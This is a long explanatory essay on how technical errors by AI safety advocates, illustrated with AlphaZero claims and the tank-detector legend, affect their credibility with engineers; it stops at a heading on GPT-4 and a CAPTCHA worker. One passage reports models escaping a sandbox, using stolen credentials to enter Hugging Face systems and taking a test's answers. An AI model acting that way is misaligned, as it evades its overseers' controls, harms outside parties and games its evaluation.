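# How technical inaccuracies by AI safety advocates affect their credibility with engineers

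## Advocates, engineers and kinds of technical error

People who warn about severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI) often support their warnings with claims about particular systems, such as what a program learned to do, how it behaved in a test, or how fast its successors are improving. Some of these claims are wrong, some overstate the evidence, and some omit circumstances that change their meaning. A technical inaccuracy is a claim about a system, study or method that a competent reader of the original source would correct. Engineers are more likely than other listeners to notice one, and they may then trust the speaker less on matters they cannot check.

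### The two parties

A safety advocate is a person or organisation that argues publicly for reducing severe risks from AI. The gravest are existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Academics, authors, campaign groups and companies can all be safety advocates, and they disagree about a great deal. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes some of these disagreements. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful general systems. ControlAI lobbies legislators and has persuaded British MPs and peers to sign a statement on extinction risk. The founders of Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, split from PauseAI after it refused to let them break the law in protests. Stop AI has also attacked Eliezer Yudkowsky,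 one of the best-known authors to warn about advanced AI. One group's error therefore does not represent the whole safety movement, although a listener unfamiliar with these groups may attribute it to all of them.

Most people in this wider movement don't need technical training. PauseAI counts thousands of supporters and volunteers in more than 15 countries. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) has the backing of PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. A finding about an AI model can pass through several of these people or groups before an engineer hears it.

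Whether companies count as safety advocates is disputed. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using "safety branding" to court investors while it weakened its safety pledges and raced to build the technology it warns about. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24. Anthropic still counts as a safety advocate under the definition above, which depends on what a party argues in public, not on its conduct. However, its conduct and commercial interests affect how far people believe it.

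The boundaries of the field are also unclear. On one simple account, any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI is AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this account fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the community that formed around existential risk, which has its own web forums, forecasting projects and prize competitions. Observers often contrast this community with "AI ethics", a neighbouring community concerned with the harms AI causes today.

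The engineering audience consists of the machine-learning researchers, software engineers and security engineers who build or study software and AI systems for a living. Many of them are also safety advocates. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Six weeks later an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he had resigned over the danger of human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, credit this with a surge of public attention. So at the top of the industry, the people worried about AI and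 the people building it are no longer separate groups. But employees of a handful of laboratories are a small part of the engineering audience, and surveys are needed to estimate how many of the others share their worry.

### Terms from machine learning

A training algorithm is the procedure that produces a model from data or experience. It runs through many examples and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of a neural network act on one another. A trained model is the network that results from one run. The same algorithm can produce a network that spots tumours in scans and, in a separate run, a network that names birds in photographs, and neither network can do the other's job. The argument over AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the laboratory DeepMind, depends on this difference between a training algorithm and a trained model.

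In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones, so the model improves through its own attempts. A "reward" is only a number used to adjust the model's weights, and the word does not imply that the model enjoys or wants anything. A large language model has learned from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. Developers usually refine it afterwards, often with reinforcement learning. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model from the system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat window. A chatbot may decline to answer a question because of a separate filter, even though the model alone might have answered.

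"Agent" is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and act on its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar definition but adds the ability to make plans. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), no definition is widely accepted, and the confusion makes research harder to reproduce. The paper uses a spectrum with five components, which a program can have to different degrees: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

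A capability test measures what a model or system can do. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Those conditions include the tools the testers supplied, any extra software around the model (scaffolding), the number of attempts, any human help, and whether the test ran in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world. Developers report many such tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, its safeguards and the tests behind both. OpenAI and Anthropic use that name, while Google publishes "model cards" for its Gemini models. Many of the most widely repeated stories about AI behaviour began in these documents, which describe the test conditions alongside the results.

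### Six kinds of inaccuracy

Suppose a laboratory publishes a system card for a language model called Kestrel. The card describes a security test on twenty practice servers in a sandbox. A tester told Kestrel to break into the servers and gave it a password for the network. Kestrel got into three of them. The table lists six ways a speaker could get this result wrong.

| Kind of inaccuracy | What goes wrong | Invented example |
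|---|---|---|
| Plain falsehood | The source contradicts the statement | "Kestrel broke into all twenty servers." |
| Scope error | The speaker says of one thing what is true of another | "Kestrel also plays chess like a master." (A different model from the same training algorithm does.) |
| Omitted condition | A circumstance of the test drops out | "Kestrel broke into three servers." (The tester had supplied a password.) |
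| Ambiguous term | A key word has several meanings, and the listener cannot tell which one applies | "Kestrel attacked the servers autonomously." |
| Inference stronger than the evidence | The facts are right and the conclusion outruns them | "Kestrel broke into three servers, so it wants to escape." |
| Claim out of date | The statement was true once | "No AI gets into more than three of the twenty." (Kestrel's successor got into eighteen.) |

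A plain falsehood is the easiest of these to settle, since anyone with the card can count the servers. An omitted condition is harder, because every word of the statement may be true. An engineer might reasonably take "autonomously" to mean that Kestrel chose its own target, when the speaker may have meant only that nobody typed commands during the attack. The fault in the sentence about escape is the inference marked by "so", not any false fact, and competent readers can disagree about how much a given result supports. Different kinds of error can also combine, as when a speaker leaves out the tester's instruction to attack and makes the inference about escape look far stronger than it is.

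Inaccuracies can understate a danger as well as exaggerate it. The outdated sentence about Kestrel, for example, understates what AI can do, and a critic of safety advocates is as likely to say it as an advocate is.

Some apparent inaccuracies are differences of standard. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that mainstream AI research tries to show what a system can do and judges it by average performance, whereas safety research has to show what a system cannot be made to do, even in the worst case. A 99.9% success rate is excellent by the ordinary standard, but a safety researcher will look at the remaining 0.1% because it might include a catastrophic failure. An engineer who hears an advocate dwell on one bad run in a thousand may call it exaggeration, but the statement is accurate if the advocate gives the rate correctly.

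### Accuracy, credibility and the truth of the conclusion

The sentence "Kestrel broke into all twenty servers, so governments should inspect AI laboratories" raises three questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the claim about Kestrel is accurate, and according to the system card it is not. The second is whether the audience finds the speaker credible, meaning how far it relies on the speaker for claims it has not checked itself. Researchers can study this only by asking or observing people. The third is whether governments should inspect laboratories, which depends on all the evidence about laboratories and inspections, of which the Kestrel test is a small part.

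Any of these answers can differ from the others. An audience that never sees the card may go on believing the speaker, and a careful speaker may be disbelieved because of an employer, a funder or a past mistake. Inspection may be justified even though this argument for it is bad, since three servers may be reason enough. Learning that the true number is three does weaken the argument, and it is some evidence that Kestrel is less dangerous than a result of twenty would suggest, but it does not show that inspection is pointless. Concluding that "the danger is not real" because "the example was wrong" goes beyond the evidence, which is one of the errors in the table.

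A claim that is false today can come true later, which complicates all three questions. If an advocate had announced in 2024 that AI models were already breaking out of their test environments and hacking outside companies, an engineer would have been right to object, because no such incident was publicly known. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had done very nearly that. According to Nolan, the models escaped a sandbox, reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, and used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face, where they took the answers to the test they were being given.

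That event does not make the imagined 2024 statement accurate, because the statement was about the systems of 2024. If the advocate had offered it as a forecast, they would deserve credit for a good one. The engineer's correction, "Models do not do that", was sound in 2024 but would have been wrong in August 2026.

Figures can become outdated within a year. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By the end of 2026 the leading models were finishing much longer tasks, so a speaker who still cited the February figure was understating what the models could do, even though the source was respectable. The number of signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" also needs a date. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave the correct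 total for July 28, but the total had passed 1,200 a day later.

### Why engineers matter to advocates

Engineers build AI systems, so most safeguards that advocates hope for will need engineers to design them and make them work. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) observes that AI researchers and engineers also have access to top decision-makers in companies and in politics. It treats them as an "epistemic community", a network of professionals whose recognised expertise gives them a claim to policy-relevant knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report*, written to inform governments, drew on more than 100 experts, and its industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An official who hears a striking claim about a model can often ask someone who has worked on one whether the claim is right.

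Campaigners themselves rely on the authority of technical experts. The headline on ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, begins "Top experts say". A group that argues this way risks losing a good deal of credibility if experts publicly disown its examples.

Engineers can also check what advocates tell them, but only when a claim comes with enough data, code, proof or detail for an outsider to test it. Many claims about AI do not. Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. The sample was small and coded by one person, so the true share of papers citing such checks could be well above zero (the 95% interval runs up to 27.8%), but independent checking is evidently not routine. Nine of the ten papers did discuss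 their own limitations.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that skill in developing AI is not skill in AI safety, and compares an engineer who dismisses the risk to a cement expert who gives opinions on where a building's emergency exits should go. Although the comparison is unkind to engineers who have studied the question and doesn't excuse advocates who get technical facts wrong, the distinction is real. An engineer can establish from the system card in a few minutes that Kestrel entered three servers and not twenty, but the card cannot settle what Kestrel's successors will do in five years.

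## AlphaZero: what was general about it and what was claimed

AlphaZero is DeepMind's name for both a training algorithm for board games and the programs it produced. In December 2017 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, reported that the algorithm had learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from little more than the rules and had beaten a leading program in each game. DeepMind had trained a separate program for each game. People who warn about advanced AI soon cited AlphaZero as a sign of how fast and how broadly machines could learn. Much of what they wrote was correct, but because the programs share a name, a reader who hears that AlphaZero mastered three games may picture one program that can play all three.

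### How the algorithm works

Conventional chess programs of the time, such as Stockfish, scored positions using hand-picked features, including pawn structure and king safety, and searched tens of millions of positions a second. In the 2017 preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues replaced the handmade scoring with a neural network. They extended the method of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-only program that DeepMind had announced two months earlier.

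The network takes a board position and outputs a list of probabilities, p, with an entry for each possible move. It also outputs a number, v, which estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The weights start at random values, so at first neither output is useful.

Before every move, the program looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search. During training it runs 800 simulations per move, each of which follows one line of play from the current position to the edge of what the search has explored. At each step, a simulation favours moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to positions with a high average value. The network then evaluates the position at the end of the line, and the program adds this value to the averages for the moves that led there. As the search continues,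 the program tries promising moves more often. It then converts the number of simulations that began with each move into a new list of probabilities, π. If 600 of the 800 simulations began with one move and 200 with another, π gives those moves probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

The program plays complete games against itself in this way, choosing moves for both sides in proportion to π, with some added randomness so that it tries unfamiliar moves. At the end of a game the rules fix the result, z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

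l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The cross-entropy term, −π·log p, grows as the network's move probabilities depart from those of the search. In the example with two moves, a network that gives each move a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, while one that matches the search exactly scores 0.56, the lowest possible value. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant, c. It discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from fitting chance features of particular games.

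Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network would pick on its own. Training brings the network closer to the search's choices, so the next search starts from a better network. This cycle repeats without using human games at any point.

### One algorithm, three players

DeepMind had good reason to call the training algorithm general. To extend it from Go to chess and shogi, the researchers mainly removed features that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected each board to get eight training positions, which works because Go's rules are the same in every direction. Pawns in chess move only forwards, so AlphaZero did not use this method. AlphaGo Zero had also predicted the probability of a win, while AlphaZero predicted the expected result, which allows for draws. Silver and colleagues used the same network design and settings for all three games,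 except that they scaled the exploratory randomness to the typical number of legal moves.

The trained models were not general. According to the preprint, "We trained a separate instance of *AlphaZero* for each game." The three networks also differ in shape, so a Go position would not fit into the chess network. The chess network takes in 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves. The shogi network takes in 362 grids of 9 × 9 and chooses among 11,259. The Go network takes in 17 grids of 19 × 19 and chooses among 362 moves, one for each point on the board and one for passing. People wrote each of these encodings from the rules of the game, but their exact form seems to have mattered little, since a plainer encoding of chess and shogi moves gave almost the same final strength after slightly slower training.

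AlphaZero also depended on a perfect simulator. The programmers supplied the exact rules, and the search used them to work out the position after any sequence of moves, detect the end of a game and score it. A company planning a new product has no such simulator, because no program can compute exactly how its customers and rivals will respond. Chess, shogi and Go are also unusually tidy in having only two players, no element of chance and no hidden information.

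DeepMind was open in the preprint about the separate instances and the supplied rules, but its abstract made a looser claim of superhuman performance "in many challenging domains". Silver, Hubert and colleagues changed "domains" to "games" in the final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which *Science* printed in December 2018. Yet the short summary accompanying the article was headed "One program to rule them all" and described a single program that had taught itself Go, chess and shogi. A careful reader without technical training could have got the scope error from that summary.

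### Four hours on 5,000 chips

The most famous number about AlphaZero is the four hours of training it needed to overtake Stockfish. During those hours, DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, to generate self-play games, and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the weights. In matches, the trained program ran on a single machine with 4 TPUs. DeepMind said a first-generation TPU runs a trained network about as fast as a Titan V, a high-end graphics card.

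| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program overtaken | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Lee |
| Time to overtake it, 2017 preprint | 4 hours | under 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Time to overtake it, 2018 version | 4 hours | 2 hours | 30 hours |
| Full training, 2017 preprint | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Full training, 2018 version | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Self-play games, 2017 preprint | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
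| Self-play games, 2018 version | 44 million | 24 million | 140 million |

AlphaGo Lee is the version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. "Overtaking" a program meant reaching a higher rating in test games at one second per move. DeepMind held longer matches after training, and in the preprint the chess program beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

The chess and shogi figures barely changed between the two versions, but the Go figures changed substantially. The *Science* abstract also dropped the preprint's claim that AlphaZero had become superhuman at all three games within 24 hours, which the new Go figure would not have supported. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, asked whether the change was a typing error. The other numbers are more consistent with a different training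 run. Both versions report 700,000 updates of the weights, but the later run played nearly seven times as many games, so each update could draw on many more new games. The later run also overtook AlphaGo Lee after 74,000 updates, compared with 165,000 in the earlier run. DeepMind used 16 chips to adjust the weights in 2018, down from 64, and the main text of the *Science* article gives no reason for any of these changes.

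"Four hours" is accurate for chess, but it leaves out how many games and how much hardware the training took. AlphaZero learned in much less time than people do, but it needed many more games. If games came at a steady rate, the chess program had played about 19 million by the time it passed Stockfish. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 219,000. The same amount of self-play would have taken about seven months on a single machine with 4 TPUs.

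### Claims about generality

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, features AlphaZero prominently in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risks. He writes that, most importantly, AlphaZero "could do more than play chess", because "the very same algorithm" had also learned Go. He calls "this generality" the most impressive feature of cutting-edge AI and says it has revived the ambition of matching every aspect of human intelligence.

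Ord's statement about the algorithm is accurate. His error of scope is to move from the algorithm to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be a single system with abilities across the whole range of human thought. AlphaZero showed that one training procedure could produce several specialists. Ord also cites DeepMind's earlier work on Atari video games as a "proof of concept for artificial general agents", but that work also used one algorithm to produce a different network for each game. A general training algorithm is a good reason to expect more specialists, perhaps in quick succession, but whether it is also a step towards a general agent was contested in 2020. Ord was right that results like these had encouraged researchers to aim for AGI, and DeepMind itself presented AlphaZero as progress towards a system that could learn any game.

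Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, had warned against this confusion five months before the AlphaZero preprint. In *Some advice for journalists writing about artificial intelligence* (2017), he told reporters to ask whether it is the same neural network that plays both *Space Invaders* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and answered that "it isn't". He pointed out that two separate systems sound like one general machine when a journalist writes that a company's AI could already drive and can now write poetry too. He also recommended asking how a system would cope with a slightly different problem. AlphaZero might have needed training from scratch even for a board of a different size.

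In August 2025, LLRX's *1500 Years Versus 4 Hours* still presented AlphaZero's four hours of chess training as a case study suggesting that AGI "may be closer than widely believed". By then, language models offered far better evidence about general ability, for or against, than a board-game program from 2017. The article also claims that AlphaZero taught itself more about chess in those four hours than humans had uncovered in 1,500 years. Match results measure how well a program plays, but how much it "knows" compared with centuries of chess literature is a much vaguer question.

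### Claims about speed and cost

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, brought AlphaZero to a much wider audience with *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay in *The Atlantic* in June 2018. He wrote that the program had reached "on its own", in a few hours of self-play, a level of skill that took human beings 1,500 years. He was right that it started from the rules and used no human games. But he left out the 5,000 chips, the millions of games and the researchers who designed the search, and those omissions give the comparison of hours with centuries much of its force. Kissinger then asked where AI would be in five years if it could master chess so rapidly. That question rests on a contested inference from chess to other fields, since a diplomat cannot gain experience by playing millions of practice games as a chess program can.

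A year later Kissinger returned to AlphaZero in an *Atlantic* article with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The passage reproduced in Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI* (2019) is more careful. It says that people taught AlphaZero the rules, and that it trained by self-play and became the best chess player in the world in less than 24 hours, surpassing grandmasters and the strongest earlier program. All of this is accurate for chess.

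Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, as part of a long-running argument with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thinks a single AI project could improve so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world behind, which the two of them call "foom". Hanson expects broad ability to build up gradually from many tools and many firms. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* begins with a sentence stating that AlphaGo Zero "uses 4 TPUs" and that it became superhuman after three days of self-play. Together, these facts suggest that a machine with four chips taught itself Go in three days.

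*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) calculated from DeepMind's figures that it did not. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. One machine could have made only 648,000 moves in that time, enough for about 3,000 games at an average of 211 moves each. DeepMind must therefore have run about 1,595 machines in parallel, with 6,380 TPUs in total. Renting that many chips would have cost about $3 million, and repeating DeepMind's longer 40-day run would have cost about $35 million. DeepMind's article described one self-play machine without saying how many there were, so Yudkowsky's omission came partly from his source.

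The omitted machines show that a small group with a few chips could not have done the same. They do less to weaken Yudkowsky's main point, which was that Go programs had gone from posing no challenge to professionals to playing far beyond human level in about two years. He also acknowledged that Google's chips might be the reason nobody else could build such a program. He avoided the scope error by granting that Go is a closed system that allows self-play and that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI".

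Yudkowsky returned to AlphaZero in "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, writing that it had surpassed all of humanity's accumulated knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play, without learning from human games. If "knowledge" means playing strength, the 30 hours reported in the *Science* version support his claim. He used the example to argue that an AI will not stall at human level just because it has run out of people to learn from, which is correct for games with exact rules and a clear winner. He also concluded that human learning speed will not hold back a general AI. That inference is contested, because outside such games a machine may have to wait for real-world events to gain experience.

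### Claims about beating human experts

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told a TED audience that AlphaZero's most impressive feat was that it "crushed human AI researchers" who had spent decades handcrafting game-playing software (Tegmark, 2018, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*). For chess, this description is colourful but fair. The chess program Stockfish contained decades of human work on evaluating positions and pruning searches, and AlphaZero beat it soundly with an evaluation it had learned itself. But AI researchers also built AlphaZero, including its tree search, so the contest was between two groups of researchers with different methods. A listener who takes the phrase literally might think AlphaZero had outperformed scientists at science, which it was not able to do.

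The line fits Go less well. AlphaZero won by 60 games to 40 against another self-taught DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for three days. DeepMind did not report a match against the version that had trained for 40 days. Tegmark's description of AlphaZero as the world's best Go player therefore went further than the results, at least if other programs count as players.

*The Precipice* has a similar problem with a quotation. Ord says that AlphaZero far surpassed every human at Go within eight hours, describes the best players' shock at being beaten so decisively, and quotes the champion Ke Jie's remark that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about the game. Ke wrote this around New Year 2017, about eleven months before the AlphaZero preprint, after losing online to AlphaGo Master. Ord's passage is about learning from scratch, but Master's training began with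 human games, and neither AlphaZero publication reports a match against a person. The eight-hour figure was also out of date, since DeepMind had replaced it with 30 hours more than a year before the book came out. Correcting both details would leave Ord's argument largely unchanged, because self-taught programs did become far stronger at Go than any human.

### Objections from researchers

The most detailed criticism of AlphaZero concerned the term *tabula rasa*, or blank slate, which DeepMind had used for its method. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018), a cognitive scientist, treats thinking as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would get nearly everything from experience, but AlphaZero's programmers had supplied the tree search, the rules, the board layout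 and a network design (convolution) that recognises a pattern wherever it appears on the board. DeepMind's older Atari system had less built in, with neither game rules nor tree search. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried that system on Go and never reported the failure, though he had no evidence that it had.

He concluded that AlphaZero's methods would probably work for other two-player games without chance or hidden information, but might not work for other kinds of games, let alone for thinking in general. He was criticizing DeepMind's presentation, not safety advocates, and the advocates' central factual claim is still correct. AlphaZero did work out its strategy without human games, and tree search contains no advice about chess. His objection does weaken the inference that the same methods would work wherever people wanted to apply them.

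Marcus thought that understanding language would probably require built-in machinery for handling the tree structure of sentences, but large language models have since managed without it. DeepMind also removed one of the conditions he had stressed with MuZero, a program announced in 2019 that learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of computing them from supplied rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and also learned Atari games, again with a separate network for each game.

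In his reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson accepted that AlphaGo Zero was a fine achievement but questioned what a single achievement could prove. He argued that computer science has produced simple, general tools for decades, and that many of them are superhuman. No person can sort a list as fast as a sorting algorithm or fit a line to data as well as linear regression. He argued that these tools have not added up to broad intelligence because most useful software combines many of them with many details specific to the job. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and thought the complexity of systems that already have broad abilities, such as the human brain, would be better evidence.

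Yudkowsky had argued that the result should surprise anyone who believed capable AI needs a large store of accumulated knowledge, since a program that discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go had ended up stronger. He has the better argument about Go itself. But the two men disagreed about how many of the thousands of kinds of work in an economy resemble Go, and no Go match could settle that.

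Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, addressed another fear, that a specialised program might turn into a general agent by improving itself. They separate an agent's beliefs, which learning can improve, from its desires, which direct its actions. (A desire in this sense requires no feelings, and even a thermostat has one.) They describe AlphaZero's desire as arranging pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it had the broader desire to win chess matches, and suitable beliefs about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. They argue that an agent can derive new desires only from those it already has, unless something outside it intervenes, and that a narrow desire cannot give rise to a broader one. AlphaZero would therefore not acquire other desires by getting better at chess.

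The exception for outside influences matters a great deal. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence* points out that a network with random weights has no desires, so any it ends up with must come from the process that adjusts its weights. If the training environment is rich enough, that process might turn a network that is not a general agent into one. Jebari and Lundborg are right about AlphaZero, whose training involved nothing except a board game. Their argument is much less reassuring about systems trained on a wide range of material, and they still called for people to monitor and guide the development of AI.

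### After language models

Ord has since described AlphaZero much more narrowly. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast on global risks, he said that the leading systems of 2019 had been "actually quite narrow". He noted that AlphaZero could play three games, but not games of chance or games with hidden information, such as card games. He guessed that language models were "thousands of times more general", but admitted that generality is hard to measure. His account of AlphaZero is now much closer to DeepMind's results, although "it could play three different games" still treats three separately trained players as one.

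*The Precipice* had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten. When the interviewer asked whether that figure had gone up or down, Ord was not sure. He thought it was good news that language models learn about human values from human writing, whereas the game-playing systems had no concept of values at all. But he also thought the commercial race between AI companies would lead them to cut corners.

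AlphaZero was not good evidence that a general agent existed in 2017 or soon would, but several arguments about AI risk do not depend on that. One is that human performance is not a ceiling for machines, and AlphaZero's Go is a clear example. Another is that a system might pass human level too quickly for anyone to study it on the way. AlphaZero passed it within hours in chess and shogi, given an exact simulator, a clear score and thousands of chips. How far this result carries over to messier tasks is still debatable. The claim that capable AI systems would resist being switched off rests on other reasoning, and AlphaZero neither strengthens nor weakens it. AlphaZero gives the least support to the scenario in which a narrow program suddenly becomes general through its own efforts.

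Single trained models with broad ability arrived soon after AlphaZero, though that does not make AlphaZero itself general in retrospect. The same language model can translate a letter, correct a program and discuss a point of law. Ord was right to take the prospect of general AI seriously in 2020, and Kissinger's question about the next five years looks more reasonable now, since the public was using GPT-4 by 2023. Togelius's 2017 statement that no AI system he had heard of could do more than a few different tasks is out of date.

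The route to general systems was also quite different from the one AlphaZero suggested. AlphaZero's main selling point was that it needed no human data, while language models owe their breadth to an enormous amount of human writing. Anyone extrapolating from AlphaZero might have expected the first general systems to teach themselves from nothing and to know little about people. The evidence on the "foom" debate is mixed. One network design has proved useful for a wide variety of tasks, as Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture would suggest. But these models absorbed knowledge humanity had built up over centuries, and some of the world's largest companies paid for them, which fits Hanson's view better.

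### Reactions from engineers

Very few engineers seem to have commented publicly on how safety advocates used AlphaZero. Most of the technical complaints were about DeepMind. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected in December 2017 that the match settings had put his program at a disadvantage. In the 2018 version of the paper, DeepMind reported a longer match, with different hardware and time controls, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine (2018), "I'm not sure the ideas in AlphaZero generalize readily." Yamashita's question about Go training times was also a check on DeepMind's figures.

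The closest to a direct response is Scientific American's *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI*, a blog post answering Kissinger's 2018 essay. According to its subheading, the facts suffer when famous people issue ill-informed warnings about dangers to human survival. The post connects factual error with credibility, but it gives one author's view and criticizes Kissinger's warning as a whole. Mind Matters reported that fellows of the Walter Bradley Center had answered the AlphaZero claims in Kissinger's later article. The center belongs to the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design, so its fellows' views are weak evidence of what engineers in general believed.

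Some readers' comments under Togelius's post give a better sense of the mood, although they appear to be older than AlphaZero. A data scientist complained that he had to explain almost every week that no robot uprising was coming. He blamed popular science media and science fiction for the idea, and added that nobody he knew who worked with AI was worried. Another reader thought that anyone who called AI an existential threat had never taken part in a large software project. The data scientist was plainly irritated by bad reporting, but he did not say it was the reason he doubted the danger.

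## How test results change when they are retold

Most of the mistakes about AlphaZero came from confusing an algorithm with the programs it produced. Stories about how AI systems behave in tests are more often inaccurate because someone leaves out the test conditions. Details such as who typed a command or chose the target may look small, but omitting them can hide how much of the behaviour came from the testers. One of the oldest such stories describes a test that probably never took place.

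### The tank detector

In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers photograph similar stretches of forest with and without tanks, then train a network on half of the pictures. It sorts the other half perfectly, but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tries it on new photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

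Yudkowsky told the story this way in 2008 to show that a system can pass its makers' tests and still have learned the wrong thing. He warned that he had never found an original source and that the parable "might or might not be fact". Others were less careful and told it as fact. The textbook *The Essentials of Computer Organization and Architecture* stated that the US military had carried out such a project. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 2011 that it had happened at an American research institution, and attributed the result to two rolls of film that had been developed differently.

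The blogger jefftk tried to trace the story in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) and got no further back than a 1992 article. Gwern collected many more versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they differ on almost everything, including the decade, the country, whether the camera was in a satellite or on the ground, and whether the giveaway was clouds, shadows or film.

The tank story most likely began with a question from the audience. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky by email that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where someone presented a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin said at the talk that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not tell Yudkowsky that anyone had confirmed this.

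Gwern thinks the talk was about a project by L. N. Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper on it in 1964. Their method reduced aerial photographs to outlines, which removes overall brightness, so the mistake may not even have been possible. The Army then classified the final reports, which made a public rebuttal difficult. This reconstruction is partly conjecture, but it explains how a question could have been retold as something that happened. The weather also changed between versions, from sunshine on the tanks in Fredkin's to cloud in Yudkowsky's.

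Gwern found a similar change in a story with a known source. In 2017 a writer described a network that was meant to tell wolves from dogs but had by accident learned to look for snow in the background. The network existed, but its makers had trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice the fault when shown an explanation of its decisions.

Networks do sometimes learn accidental features of their training pictures. Gwern thinks the tank story exaggerates this problem, partly because developers now routinely brighten, darken and crop training images at random, which makes overall brightness a poor clue. He recommends using documented examples instead, and paying more attention to systems that competently pursue the wrong goal. He had begun the search hoping to find a proper source for a story that would be useful to AI safety research. The correction therefore came from someone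 sympathetic to the advocates who used the story, and it did little to weaken their argument.

### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA worker

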